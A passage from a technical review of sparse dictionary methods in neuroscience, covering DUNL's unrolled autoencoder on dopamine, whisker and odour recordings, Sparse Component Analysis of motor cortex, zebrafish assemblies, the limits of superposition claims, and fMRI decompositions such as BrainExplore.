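where **y** is the recording and every kernel has length 1. The first term is small if the recording is probable under the model. With Gaussian noise it amounts to the squared reconstruction error, so the loss is the same as that of an L1 sparse autoencoder. An optional further term penalises jagged kernels.

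### Turning an algorithm into an autoencoder

A classical way to find the codes for given kernels is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA). It starts with all strengths at zero and repeats one update:

$$\mathbf{x}_k \leftarrow S_{\alpha\lambda}\big(\mathbf{x}_k + \alpha\,\mathbf{h}_k \star (\mathbf{y}-\hat{\mathbf{y}})\big) .$$

The algorithm uses the current strengths to predict the recording, $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$, and subtracts this prediction from the real recording. It then slides each kernel along the error to measure how well the two match at every time step (the operation ⋆), and adds a fraction α of the match to the strengths. The function *S* then moves every strength towards zero by αλ, and sets those within αλ of zero to exactly zero. If strengths can't be negative, *S* is a ReLU with a bias.

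Each update consists of linear operations followed by a simple nonlinear function, like a layer of a neural network. Algorithm unrolling uses this resemblance to build a network with one layer per iteration. According to *Deep Unrolled Recovery in Sparse Biological Imaging* (2021), Gregor and LeCun introduced the idea in 2010 and trained their network on pairs of measurements and known signals. Nobody knows the true events in a neural recording, so DUNL needs another training target. *Algorithm Unrolling* (2019) describes a network that learns to reconstruct its input, with the unrolled algorithm as the encoder and the dictionary as the decoder. In DUNL, every encoder layer and the decoder use the same kernels, so the network's trained weights are the kernels.

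An ordinary sparse autoencoder's encoder resembles a single ISTA update with its own weights. In the example, the kernel's matches with the trace at the first four time steps are 2.4, 9.8, 12.4 and 4.8. With α = 0.5 and no penalty, the first layer returns strengths of 1.2, 4.9, 6.2 and 2.4, so it detects four events. After four layers the strengths are about 0, 5.8, 8.5 and 1.3, and further layers bring them closer to the correct values of 0, 5, 10 and 0. Tolooshams and colleagues recommend about 100 layers if the event times are known, and about 1,000 if they are unknown and the kernels are similar. With this many layers, DUNL largely avoids the amortisation gap of one-step encoders.

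The layers also make it easy to add prior knowledge. If researchers know when the events happened, each layer sets the strengths at all other times to zero. They can also limit the number of events per trial, discourage two kernels from starting together, or use group sparsity, a penalty that encourages all neurons to respond to the same events.

### Salience and value in dopamine neurons

Many dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. Wolfram Schultz proposed that their response to a reward has two overlapping parts, an early one for salience and a later one for value. Only the later part matches the prediction error that theories of learning require. Most studies count spikes in a single time window, which mixes the two parts.

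Tolooshams and colleagues reanalysed spikes from 40 dopamine neurons in mice. The animals received between 0.1 and 20 microlitres of water, either without warning or 1.5 seconds after an odour that signalled a reward but not its size. The data included 8,786 trials, counting each neuron's trials separately. The DUNL model had three non-negative kernels of 600 milliseconds, one for the odour and two for the reward, which all neurons shared. The researchers gave the model the times of odours and rewards but not the reward sizes.

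The first reward kernel captured the burst immediately after the reward. Its strength depended on whether the mouse expected the reward but hardly on the reward's size. The second kernel captured the later response, and its strength rose with reward size. For unexpected rewards, the second kernel's strength had a clearly higher rank correlation with reward size than the average firing rate over 600 milliseconds did (p = 0.00006). For expected rewards, the advantage was statistically borderline (p = 0.050). The average firing rate became more informative when the window skipped roughly the first 125 to 150 milliseconds, where the salience response dominates, but it remained less informative than the second kernel's strength.

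The result was similar when each neuron had its own kernels and when the model used only 685 of the 8,786 trials. In simulated dopamine neurons, 14 trials per neuron were enough to recover the kernels well.

However, sparse search did not produce this separation. The sparsity penalty was zero, and both reward kernels had to start at the reward. The loss then depends only on the sum of their contributions, so the rotation problem returns. For example, suppose the early part of the response is always 3 and the late part equals the reward's value *v*. Kernels of (1, 0) and (0, 1) have strengths 3 and *v*, which correspond to salience and value. But kernels of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) reconstruct every trial equally well, with strengths 3 − 0.75*v* and 1.25*v*, so the first strength also depends on value.

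Non-negative kernels rule out only some of these alternatives. Training from different starting points tends to find the same split, which also agrees with Schultz's proposal. But other splits may still fit the data, and Ba himself asks whether components found in this way are the true ones. In the example, the second strength increases with *v* for either pair of kernels, so the finding about value is more secure than the finding that the salience response is independent of reward size.

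The comparison with older methods also suggests that sparsity was not essential. Tolooshams and colleagues applied PCA and NMF to the 600 milliseconds after each reward. One principal component carried value information, while the other mixed salience with a negative dependence on value. NMF came closer to separating the two, with one salience-like and one value-like component. Its value component correlated less well with reward size than DUNL's did, because NMF's strengths cannot be negative and so cannot represent the dip in firing after a disappointingly small reward. Tolooshams and colleagues conclude in the preprint that neither method separates salience from value as DUNL does, but NMF differs from DUNL only in degree.

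Tolooshams and colleagues repeated the experiment with calcium imaging of 56 dopamine neurons in three mice, with rewards of 0.3 to 11 microlitres. The odour came three seconds before the reward, but the calcium signal took about four seconds to fade, so the responses to the two overlapped. The model had two kernels for odours, one for those followed by a reward and one for those that were not, and three for the reward. One of the three could represent salience. The other two represented increases and decreases in value. These needed separate kernels because the indicator brightens faster than it dims, so a single shape cannot fit both. An extra penalty made these two less likely to be active together.

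DUNL separated salience from value less cleanly than it did with spikes. The salience-like strength was again almost independent of reward size, and the combined value strengths increased with it. But DUNL was more informative about reward size than a four-second average only when all three reward strengths were added (p = 0.008 for expected rewards and far smaller for unexpected ones). Many neurons had no obvious salience response, possibly because the odour response still masked it. Tolooshams and colleagues attribute the advantage over the average to DUNL's removal of the lingering odour response. Removing it is useful for slow signals, but doesn't require salience and value to be separate.

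### Whisker deflections and odour pulses

In the dopamine experiments, Tolooshams and colleagues gave DUNL the times of the events. To test whether it could find them by itself, they used spikes recorded in anaesthetised rats from ten neurons in the somatosensory thalamus, which relays touch. A device deflected a whisker 16 times, once every 125 milliseconds. DUNL learned one kernel from 25 trials per neuron, with spikes counted in 5-millisecond bins, and they tested it on another 25.

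DUNL detected the deflections better than an algorithm that finds peaks in the smoothed activity. Without being given the deflection times, it explained 16% of the variance in the spike counts with 16 events per trial and 18% with up to 18 events. A generalised linear model (GLM), a regression with a fixed kernel from earlier work, was given the times but explained only 11%, or 15% if the response strength could vary between deflections. Low percentages are unsurprising for single trials in such short bins.

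A limit of 18 events, close to the true number, also helped DUNL, as did group sparsity, which pooled evidence across neurons. Without group sparsity, the detected times were less consistent. Tolooshams and colleagues also selected ten responsive neurons from a larger set. The learned kernel resembled the whisker's velocity, which they interpret as a sign that the neurons encode velocity. Earlier studies had reported the same. However, training started from a kernel shaped like the velocity, so the resemblance is weak evidence.

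The olfactory experiment had known event times but less predictable stimuli. Tolooshams and colleagues recorded 770 neurons in the anterior piriform cortex (an olfactory area) of three mice over 17 sessions. In each trial, 50-millisecond odour pulses arrived at random times over five seconds, at average rates of 0.5 to 4 per second. DUNL learned a single one-second kernel for each neuron. At the highest rate, about four responses overlap at any moment, so averaging the activity after each pulse would mix them.

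The kernels fell into four groups. Pulses increased firing in three of them, with different time courses, and suppressed it in the fourth. To check the grouping, the researchers repeated it on random samples of 90% of the neurons and measured the agreement (1 means identical groups). It was 0.94 for three groups, 0.96 for four, 0.95 for five and 0.77 for six. The variety of responses therefore seems reliable, but the number four is partly the researchers' choice. A later study, *Perception and neural representation of intermittent odor stimuli in mice*, used DUNL in much the same way, with known pulse times and one kernel per neuron.

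### Dopamine axons in an exploring mouse

The least controlled recording came from one mouse that spent 90 minutes in a box with various objects. Fourteen optical fibres measured calcium in dopamine axons across the striatum, a region that receives much of the midbrain's dopamine signal. The event times were unknown, so DUNL had to find them along with one 1.5-second kernel for each fibre.

The kernels were wider in the ventral (lower) striatum than in the dorsal (upper) striatum, as an earlier study had found in structured tasks. A control fibre that collected no signal from the brain produced a kernel of almost zero amplitude, which suggests that DUNL was not just turning noise into events. Because the analysis used a single kernel per fibre, it could only describe the typical response at each site and could not separate different kinds of event.

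Costa, Matias and colleagues (2025) attempted that separation in *Sparse autoencoders for mechanistic insights on neural computation in naturalistic experiments*, a COSYNE conference abstract. They also used fibre photometry, in a mouse exploring objects in a box. They hypothesised that dopamine axons in the ventral striatum encode only value, while those in the dorsal striatum also respond to events such as movement and threat. They fitted DUNL with different numbers of kernels and degrees of sparsity and looked for the most stable fit at each fibre. The most stable fit had one kernel in the ventral striatum and two in the dorsal striatum.

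This agrees with the hypothesis, but the number of kernels is only indirect evidence about what the axons encode. Responses to value and threat would share a kernel if they had the same shape, and a single value signal can require two kernels if the indicator rises faster than it falls, as in the calcium experiment. Researchers would have to compare the detected events with the mouse's behavior to distinguish these possibilities, and the abstract reports no such comparison. It also gives no numerical results, so its conclusion is preliminary.

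### Simulations with known answers

Tolooshams and colleagues first tested DUNL on simulated recordings, where they knew the true kernels and event times. They simulated a neuron with two kinds of event, each occurring three times per trial at random and sometimes overlapping, and gave DUNL the number of events but not their times. DUNL recovered both kernels from as few as 25 trials. About 80% of the events it detected were within two bins (50 milliseconds) of a true one. This share was almost the same with 1,600 trials, presumably because spikes in a single trial are too noisy to locate every event. In a second simulation, they gave DUNL the event times, and its recovery of the kernels became much more robust to low firing rates and short bins.

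The third simulation tested whether researchers can find the right number of kernels. It had 1,000 neurons and five kinds of event, each occurring once per trial. With 100 trials, DUNL recovered all five kernels. When Tolooshams and colleagues set the number of kernels above five, some kernels became near-duplicates, and the results varied more between training runs. Researchers can therefore use stability across runs as a guide to choosing the number of kernels.

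Several other methods failed on such data. Sparse component analysis did not isolate the five kernels. SeqNMF, a convolutional form of NMF, recovered only one of two kernels in a separate simulation. LFADS, a deep network that estimates firing rates from spikes, reproduced the rates but did not separate the two kinds of event. Sparse component analysis and LFADS failed partly because they are designed to find activity patterns that span whole trials and are shared by many neurons. The simulated data also came from DUNL's own model, with fixed kernels and sparse events. The simulations therefore show that the training procedure works when the model is right, but not how often real neurons respond with a fixed shape.

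### How DUNL differs from a language-model autoencoder

DUNL, which Ba calls a convolutional sparse autoencoder, finds patterns in one neuron's activity over time, whereas a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model's activations finds patterns across many units at one moment. Even when neurons share kernels, each neuron has its own response strengths, so a kernel is not a direction in the population's activity space.

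The dictionaries also differ greatly in size. The three kernels in the dopamine spike experiment have 24 time bins each, or 72 numbers in total, while the largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained has about 67 million decoder weights. DUNL can learn from a few hundred trials mainly because it has so few numbers to fit.

The researchers also supplied much of the structure that a language-model autoencoder has to discover:

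| Recording | Event times | Kernels | Sparsity penalty λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine neurons, spikes | known | 3, shared by all neurons | 0 |
| Dopamine neurons, calcium | known | 5, shared by all neurons | 0 |
| Thalamus, spikes | unknown, at most 18 per trial | 1, shared by all neurons | 0.03 |
| Piriform cortex, spikes | known | 1 per neuron | varied |
| Dopamine axons, photometry | unknown | 1 per fibre | 0.25 |

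In the dopamine and odour experiments, the event times were known. This made the codes sparse without a sparsity penalty, so DUNL only had to learn the shapes and strengths of the responses, much as a GLM with adjustable kernels would. In the thalamus and photometry experiments, DUNL did search for sparse events, but it used only one kernel and so did not have to separate different kinds of event. Among these experiments, only the simulations required it to find unknown event times and separate several kernels at once. Costa and colleagues tried both on real data, but had no known events against which to check the result.

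The noise model seems to matter less. Tolooshams and colleagues cite earlier work in which a Gaussian model of spikes increased the recovery error, but the learned parameters still correlated with the true ones. In the dopamine data, NMF found components similar to DUNL's without modeling spike noise. Its main disadvantage was that the strengths of its components could not be negative.

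## Finding features in populations of recorded neurons

DUNL's kernels describe single neurons over time, not features that many neurons encode jointly. A sparse autoencoder can be used to look for joint features, but few published studies appear to have trained one directly on neural recordings. Neuroscientists have more often used sparse methods from their own field, which assume far fewer features than neurons.

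### NLDisco

The tool taken most directly from AI interpretability is NLDisco (Neural Latent Discovery), a software package for several kinds of neural recording. *NLDisco* (Pouget, Bhagat and Molas-Medina, 2025), a poster at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, presents the package. For spike recordings, a sparse encoder-decoder model learns to reconstruct every neuron's spike count in each short time bin. Researchers then look for latents that correspond to specific behavioural or environmental variables, which is the aim given on the workshop's tutorial page, Data on the Brain and Mind's *NLDisco*. If a latent is active only while a mouse is in one corner of its cage, for example, the latent's dictionary pattern shows which neurons jointly encode that corner.

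Some matches will be accidental. If researchers compare each of a dictionary's 800 latents with 20 variables, about 160 of the 16,000 comparisons would pass a significance threshold of 0.01 by chance. Behaviour and neural activity both change slowly, which makes accidental matches even more likely. A match is convincing only if it also holds in data the researchers did not use to find it.

The abstract, *A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery*, reports that NLDisco recovered the true features of a synthetic dataset. It gives no recovery score, no explanation of how the developers generated the data and no result from a real recording. The missing details matter because the difficulty of recovery depends on how many features there are per neuron, how many are active at once and how noisy the data are. Plascencia's autoencoders reconstructed noise-free data almost perfectly without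 recovering the dictionary. The test therefore shows that NLDisco can work under some conditions, but not that those conditions resemble a brain recording.

In the other recent applications of sparse autoencoders to neural data, Costa and colleagues used signals from single optical fibres, and Freeman and colleagues used the internal activity of a trained model. Better evidence from real populations of neurons comes from two methods that neuroscientists developed to analyse them.

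### Sparse Component Analysis

Most neurons in a monkey's motor cortex are active both while the monkey prepares to reach and while it reaches, with no clear link between a neuron's activity in the two periods. PCA components often mix preparation and movement as much as the neurons do. Because of the rotation problem, PCA can find the right low-dimensional space but the wrong axes within it (Musacchio, 2026, *Sparse component analysis*). Researchers have usually solved this by dividing each trial into phases themselves, which works only if they already know the phases.

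Sparse Component Analysis (SCA), the method of Zimnik, An and colleagues, in *Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity*, uses sparsity instead. It looks for factors, which are signals shared by many neurons, by minimising

$$\|W(X-XUV)\|_F^2+\lambda_{\text{sparse}}\|XU\|_1+\lambda_{\text{orth}}\|VV^\top-I\|_F^2 .$$

The matrix *X* holds the recording, with one row per time point and one column per neuron. *U* converts it into factors, *XU*, and *V* converts the factors back into neural activity. Each row of *V* is one factor's pattern across the neurons and has length 1. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The weights in *W* keep periods of high firing from dominating this error, so that quieter periods such as preparation also count. The second term is an L1 penalty on the factors. The third term is zero if all the patterns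 are perpendicular and grows as they overlap.

The first two terms closely resemble the loss of an L1 sparse autoencoder, but SCA's factors can be negative because its encoder has no ReLU. The third term discourages superposition. In the earlier two-neuron example, the patterns for the tone (1, 0) and the light (0, 1) are perpendicular and incur no penalty. Adding the air puff (0.6, 0.8) raises the penalty to 2λ<sub>orth</sub> × (0.6² + 0.8²) = 2λ<sub>orth</sub>. Any three patterns in two dimensions incur some penalty, since at most two can be perpendicular to each other.

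Sparsity separates two factors only if they are not active together too often. Zimnik and colleagues put the limit at an overlap of about 58%, so two processes lasting 100 milliseconds each may coincide for up to 58 milliseconds. This agrees with the limit of 41% of samples derived earlier, because two such processes that overlap for 58.6 milliseconds take 141.4 milliseconds in total, and 58.6 is 41% of 141.4. Beyond the limit, SCA returns one factor for what the two have in common and another for their difference. Zimnik and colleagues consider this acceptable, because it may be unclear whether two processes that nearly always coincide are separate at all. Only an experiment that makes them occur at different times could show whether they are.

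### Reaching, cycling and mating

Zimnik and colleagues first applied SCA to recordings of monkeys that saw one of eight targets, waited for a signal, reached for the target, held it and returned in their own time. They set SCA to find eight factors and gave it no information about the phases of the task. Three factors were active mainly before a reach, three during it, and two while the monkey held its hand in place. For every factor, a single phase accounted for more than 60% of the variance between reach directions. PCA with the same weighting explained almost exactly as much of the neural activity, but its factors mixed the phases, so sparsity made the factors clearer with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy.

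To check the separation, the researchers gave another method the timing of each phase and obtained a second set of factors. They measured how well the factors of a single phase could reconstruct each SCA factor. The average R² was 0.93, compared with 0.79 for PCA and 0.72 for randomly rotated PCA components. They also ran SCA on the waiting period alone, where preparatory activity is steady and there should be nothing to separate. Its factors were no more concentrated in time than PCA's (p = 0.68), which suggests that SCA does not simply divide continuous activity into segments.

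The result depends partly on the overlap penalty. When λ<sub>orth</sub> was zero and too many factors were requested, SCA assigned outward and return reaches to largely separate factors, even though an independent measure showed that the two kinds of reach shared many of their dimensions. ICA and NMF made the same kind of error when Zimnik and colleagues requested many components.

With a suitable number of components, the older methods did better. On a measure of how strongly factors concentrated in one phase, SCA and NMF both scored 1.30, PCA followed by a varimax rotation (which turns the axes to make the components sparser) scored 1.12, and ICA scored 1.05. NMF explained much less of the activity, because its non-negative components cannot represent a signal that rises for leftward reaches and falls for rightward ones. Zimnik and colleagues conclude that no alternative performed as well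 as SCA overall. However, all the methods that separated the phases encourage sparsity in some way, so SCA's advantage over them is smaller than its advantage over PCA.

In a second task, monkeys turned a hand pedal for between half a cycle and seven cycles. SCA again found factors for preparation, movement and posture. It also found new factors that were active for about half a second before the monkey stopped, but it remains unclear whether they prepare the stop or carry it out. The same factors were active in the same order during four-cycle and seven-cycle movements, but the middle part lasted longer in the seven-cycle movements.

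In a third task, monkeys pedalled with either arm or both, with recordings from 586 neurons across both hemispheres. Most neurons were active during movements of either arm, but SCA found separate factors for the left and right arms. Both sets of factors became active when both arms moved, but the combination was not purely additive, because a few factors appeared only in two-armed movement and the total activity was weaker than the sum of the activity for each arm alone. These recordings came from earlier experiments, according to Northwestern University's *New Analytic Method Reveals ‘Building Blocks’ of Brain Activity*.

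In the last animal dataset, Zimnik and colleagues applied SCA to calcium imaging of 49 to 54 neurons in each of eight male worms (*C. elegans*) during mating. They compared each factor with up to twelve kinds of behaviour, such as turning or searching for the vulva, which is similar to the comparison NLDisco is meant for. The correlation with the best-matching behaviour averaged 0.47 for SCA and 0.37 for PCA (p < 0.001). Choosing the best of several matches inflates the averages for both methods.

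Worm neurons have known identities, so the researchers could also check the patterns against earlier findings about those neurons. The factor for turning had a large weight on PVV, a neuron that earlier work had linked to turning. Factors for copulation appeared in all six worms that copulated, with large weights on neurons known to be involved. The researchers could also use the patterns from one worm to predict the behaviour of others. Such checks are much harder in a mouse or monkey, where researchers record different neurons in each animal.

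### Subskills in the motor cortex

Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025) later used SCA to test how many different computations the motor cortex performs, in *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*. They trained two macaques to control the height of a Pac-Man icon by pressing on a fixed handle. The monkeys had to follow 12 or 11 force profiles, including steady pressure, ramps and oscillations of up to 3 hertz. The arm did not move and the force was always in the same direction, so a simple account of motor cortex would predict simple activity.

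The researchers recorded 1,257 neurons in one monkey and 864 in the other, pooled over many sessions, and averaged the activity over trials. Explaining 90% of the variance took more than 75 principal components for these neurons but only four for motor units, which reflect the output of single neurons in the spinal cord. SCA resolved about 26 factors in one monkey, and an average force profile engaged 7.3 of them. In the other monkey, it resolved about 24, and an average force profile engaged 6.3.

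Some factors were active only when force rose slowly, others when it fell slowly, and others during fast oscillations. When a force profile combined several of these patterns, the corresponding factors became active in sequence or together. Amematsro and colleagues interpret these groups of factors as subskills, computations that the motor cortex combines as the task requires. No factor contributed more than 6.3% of the captured variance, and a conventional analysis might have discarded many of them. Yet together the factors predicted the force with an R² of 0.98, and removing the group for slowly rising force made the prediction worse specifically when force was rising slowly.

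SCA did not produce sparse factors from the motor units, even when the researchers strengthened the sparsity penalty, so the sparsity in the motor cortex is unlikely to come from the method alone. Another experiment supports interpreting the factors as subskills. The monkeys learned an inverted version of the game, in which pressing harder moved the icon down. Neural activity differed between the normal and inverted versions even when the forces matched. The activity changed much less when the researchers instead made the handle less sensitive, so that the game eventually required pressing 67% harder.

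The number of subskills is less certain than their existence. The groups of factors are only approximate, and Amematsro and colleagues accept that some subskills may be variations of each other. They also say there may be more active factors than they could resolve.

### Assemblies in the zebrafish brain

Zebrafish larvae are transparent enough for a microscope to image most of the brain's neurons at once. In *Neural assemblies uncovered by generative modeling explain whole-brain activity statistics* (2023), van der Plas, Tubiana and colleagues recorded about 40,000 neurons in each of eight larvae for about 25 minutes, without presenting any stimulus. They converted the calcium signals into estimated spikes and looked for assemblies, groups of neurons that tend to fire together.

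Their method, the compositional restricted Boltzmann machine (cRBM), has one layer of units for the neurons and another of hidden units for the assemblies. It learns how probable each combination of activity is. If $v_i$ is 1 when neuron *i* fires and 0 otherwise, and $h_\mu$ is the activity of hidden unit μ, the probability is proportional to $e^{-E}$, where

$$E=-\sum_i g_i v_i+\sum_\mu U_\mu(h_\mu)-\sum_{i,\mu}w_{i\mu}v_i h_\mu .$$

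The first sum reflects how readily each neuron fires on its own, and the second reflects how each hidden unit's activity is distributed. In the third, a positive weight $w_{i\mu}$ makes neuron *i* and hidden unit μ more likely to be active together. The model has no direct connections between neurons, so it can account for correlations between them only through shared assemblies.

The cRBM penalizes its weights, which limits how many neurons each assembly involves. A sparse autoencoder instead limits how many latents are active at once, and each of its dictionary patterns can involve every neuron. The cRBM's hidden units were still sparsely active, with about a quarter active at a typical moment.

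Using held-out data from one fish, the researchers compared models with different numbers of hidden units and penalty strengths. The best model had 200 hidden units, and they scaled this number to the neuron count of the other fish. The model reproduced the correlations between pairs of neurons in held-out data, although they had not trained it to do so. It also reconstructed single neurons slightly better than a regression on all the other neurons did, with median scores of 0.24 and 0.20, where 1 is perfect.

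The median assembly spanned only three anatomical regions, and the middle half spanned between two and six, although the model had no information about where the neurons were. A penalty on weights favours small assemblies, but it does not alone explain this result, because a small group of neurons scattered at random would still fall in many regions. Several assemblies matched known circuits, including the left and right halves of a hindbrain circuit that controls eye movements and the direction of tail flips. Others were spread across the brain and matched the neurons that use a particular neurotransmitter.

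PCA has the same two-layer structure but no sparsity penalty. It gave most neurons small weights in many components, so these had no clear anatomical location. Sparsity made the assemblies easier to interpret but did not guarantee an accurate model. Van der Plas and colleagues also trained sparse linear variational autoencoders, which learn a probability distribution through a compressed layer. These had sparse weights too, but failed to reproduce the correlations between neurons. In *The recurrent temporal restricted Boltzmann machine captures neural assembly dynamics* (2024), Quiroz Monnens, Peters and colleagues later used a recurrent version of the Boltzmann machine to model how assembly activity changes over time.

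### Fewer components than neurons

SCA and the cRBM both describe many neurons with a small number of components. Superposition requires the opposite, more features than neurons.

| Data | Units | Components | Components per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed cycling, Zimnik and colleagues | 586 neurons | 50 | 0.09 |
| Force task, first monkey, Amematsro and colleagues | 1,257 neurons | about 26 | 0.02 |
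| Force task, second monkey, Amematsro and colleagues | 864 neurons | about 24 | 0.03 |
| Zebrafish, van der Plas and colleagues | about 40,000 neurons | about 200 | 0.005 |
| Language model, Bricken and colleagues | 512 artificial neurons | 512 to 131,072 | 1 to 256 |

The low numbers are not evidence against superposition in brains. Researchers choose the number of factors in SCA, and the overlap penalty discourages them from choosing more factors than neurons. PCA could not reveal superposition either, because it can never produce more components than there are neurons.

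The experiments also limit what any method can find. SCA can separate two features only if the task makes them vary independently, and a monkey that repeats 12 force profiles probably uses only a small part of its motor repertoire. Averaging over trials removes features that change from one trial to the next, such as the monkey's motivation. The zebrafish recordings include most of the brain's neurons and needed no averaging, but they lasted only 25 minutes and involved no stimuli, so they cannot capture everything a fish's brain represents.

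The results do show that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Amematsro and colleagues found that single neurons commonly reflected several factors, even though they recorded 48 neurons for every factor in the first monkey. Zhou and Klindt derive distributed codes for networks with too few neurons for their features, but a shortage of neurons cannot explain why these 26 factors were mixed. Mixed selectivity is therefore not enough reason to train an overcomplete dictionary.

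The share of features active at once also limits how large a dictionary can usefully be. About a quarter of the components were active over a whole force profile in the force task, and about a quarter at a single moment in the zebrafish. The spark condition requires at least twice as many neurons as active features. If a quarter of all features were active at once, it would allow at most two features per neuron, so an expansion factor of 4 or more would be pointless. Rarer features could permit a larger dictionary, but a short recording contains few examples of them.

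### What would justify an overcomplete dictionary

Even if an overcomplete sparse autoencoder reconstructs a recording better than one with as many latents as neurons, the features may not outnumber the neurons. Suppose the experimenter in the two-neuron example never uses the air puff but often presents a tone of strength 3 and a light of strength 4 together. A third latent with the pattern (0.6, 0.8) would still lower the loss by replacing two active latents with one, so the dictionary would have three latents for two features.

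Latents are also never negative. SCA can represent leftward and rightward movement as one factor that changes sign, but a sparse autoencoder needs two latents with opposite patterns. A dictionary may therefore need up to twice as many latents as neurons, even if the features could all be perpendicular.

Results from language models give another reason not to treat the number of latents as the number of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues exchanged latents between autoencoders of different sizes and found that the dictionaries were incomplete. They also trained autoencoders on the dictionary patterns of other autoencoders and found that latents could be split further. A larger dictionary trained on neural recordings could likewise divide the same features more finely.

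Latents would be better evidence if they predicted a stimulus or behaviour in new data and could not be found with a dictionary no larger than the number of neurons. They should also reappear when researchers train on separate parts of the recording. To rule out a latent for the combination of tone and light, the experimenter would have to present the tone and the light separately as well as together. If the third latent is active only when both are present, it probably represents the combination.

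Researchers could use large recordings to test the method against an approximately known answer. They could take 20 of the 1,257 neurons from the force task, so that the 26 factors outnumber the neurons, and train an overcomplete autoencoder on them. If about seven factors are active at once, the spark condition requires at least 14 neurons, so recovery might be possible, at least when noise is low. They could then compare the latents with the factors that SCA found in the full population. If the two did not match, that would mean an overcomplete dictionary cannot recover these features even when they outnumber the recorded neurons. A match would show that such a dictionary is useful for small recordings, but not that the motor cortex uses superposition, since the full population has far more neurons than factors.

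To show superposition in the brain, researchers would have to find more features than neurons representing them, including neurons they did not record. For a population of a thousand neurons, they would need to evoke well over a thousand features in different combinations, and 12 force profiles are unlikely to do that. Natural images are far more varied, and researchers have used fMRI responses to these images to test whether a larger dictionary helps.

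## Decomposing fMRI responses to natural images

Much of this work uses the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), a public collection of fMRI responses to photographs of everyday scenes. According to *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs, three times each, over 30 to 40 scanning sessions. Four of the eight completed every trial. Before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on these responses, neuroscientists had decomposed fMRI data with ICA and NMF and found a handful of interpretable components.

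### Earlier decompositions with few components

Norman-Haignere, Kanwisher and McDermott (2015), in *Distinct Cortical Pathways for Music and Speech Revealed by Hypothesis-Free Voxel Decomposition*, measured how ten people's auditory cortex responded to 165 common sounds. They arranged the responses in a matrix with one row per sound and one column for each of 11,065 voxels, and approximated this matrix as the product of two smaller ones. One holds each component's response to every sound, and the other holds each component's weight in every voxel.

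The rotation problem applies here too, so the researchers needed another assumption. They used a variant of ICA that looks for components whose weights across voxels are as far as possible from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. A sum of independent quantities is usually closer to Gaussian than the quantities themselves, so the least Gaussian weights probably belong to unmixed components. This assumption is about how each component's weights are distributed across voxels, whereas a sparse autoencoder's L1 penalty limits how many patterns are active for each stimulus.

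Six components explained more than 80% of the replicable variance, and additional components mostly fitted noise. Four followed acoustic properties such as frequency and pitch. A fifth responded to speech, including in languages the listeners did not know. The sixth responded to music. Of the 30 sounds that drove it most, 28 were music, and the other two were wind chimes and a ringtone. Single voxels were only weakly selective for music because most also contained other components.

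Khosla, Murty and Kanwisher (2022), in *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, applied NMF to NSD responses from the ventral visual pathway, which is important for recognising objects. To choose the number of components, they used a statistical criterion that weighs it against accuracy, and got about 20 per person. Five components were consistent across people, and these responded to scenes, faces, food, text and bodies. Of these responses, only the strong response to food was previously unknown.

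The food component's responses had an average correlation of 0.53 with ratings of how prominent food was in each photograph, compared with 0.41 for the 1% of voxels with the largest weights on the component. The 1% of voxels with the largest weights on the face component were as selective for faces as the component itself. Decomposition therefore helped with food, whose signal shares voxels with others, but added little for faces.

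### BrainExplore's data and autoencoder

*BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky et al., 2025) extended the search from a few components to thousands. It covered 19 regions of interest, from primary visual cortex to areas such as the extrastriate body area (EBA), which responds strongly to bodies, and the parahippocampal place area (PPA), which responds strongly to scenes. It decomposed each person's responses in each region separately with PCA, NMF, ICA and sparse autoencoders, and used single voxels as a baseline.

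About 10,000 measured responses per person is very little data for training an autoencoder, so the researchers added predicted responses to about 120,000 photographs that none of the participants had seen. The predictions came from an image-to-fMRI encoder, a network trained to predict a person's voxel responses from a photograph.

The autoencoder is the plain version with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, and its main configuration has an expansion factor of 4. A single encoder for both measured and predicted responses activated fewer latents for the predicted ones. This happened because many voxels are noisy, and the noise can't be predicted from a photograph, so the predicted responses of these voxels are close to zero. Wasserman and colleagues solved the problem by training a separate encoder for each kind of data, with a shared decoder. Each latent therefore has the same dictionary pattern for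 both, but the two encoders compute its activation differently. Every training batch contained equal numbers of measured and predicted responses, although measured ones made up only about 8% of the data.

### Labelling and scoring the patterns

There were tens of thousands of patterns, too many to inspect by hand, so Wasserman and colleagues automated the interpretation. They first built a list of concepts from the 40 most coherent patterns from every region and method, more than 10,000 in all. For each pattern, they collected the six measured and ten predicted responses that activated it most. They used a vision-language model to caption the corresponding photographs and a language model to suggest what at least half of the captions had in common. They then merged near-duplicate suggestions into about 1,300 concepts, such as "open mouth" and "stone building".

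Next, they determined which concepts apply to which photographs. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to shortlist 300 concepts for each photograph. A vision-language model then labeled each concept true or false for that photograph, and the researchers kept only the concepts that the model confirmed in a second, stricter check.

With these labels, they could score any pattern against any concept *h*. They took the 0.2% of photographs with the highest activation of the pattern and computed

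$$s = c_h \cdot \frac{\text{number of these photographs that show } h}{\text{number of these photographs}} , \qquad c_h \le 2 .$$

The factor $c_h$ raises the scores of rarer concepts. If the analysis includes predicted responses, the final score averages the scores for measured and predicted responses. A concept counts as interpretable if at least one pattern scores above 0.5 for it, or above 0.8 under a stricter criterion. The researchers used one half of the photographs to pair patterns with concepts and the other half to compute the reported scores, to avoid rewarding chance matches.

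The scores are coarse for measured responses because each is based on only about ten photographs, which is 0.2% of the roughly 5,000 in half of one person's measured set. For a concept with the maximum factor of 2, a pattern passes the 0.5 threshold if three of its ten photographs show the concept. The score also doesn't depend on how the pattern responds to the other 99.8% of photographs, so a pattern labelled "surfing" could be inactive for most pictures of surfing.

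### How many concepts each method finds

The number of interpretable concepts, averaged over the eight participants, depends heavily on whether the analysis includes predicted responses:

| Method | Measured only, above 0.5 | Measured only, above 0.8 | With predicted, above 0.5 | With predicted, above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42.1 | 4.5 | 86.5 | 15.9 |
| PCA | 20.4 | 4.2 | 78.5 | 11.1 |
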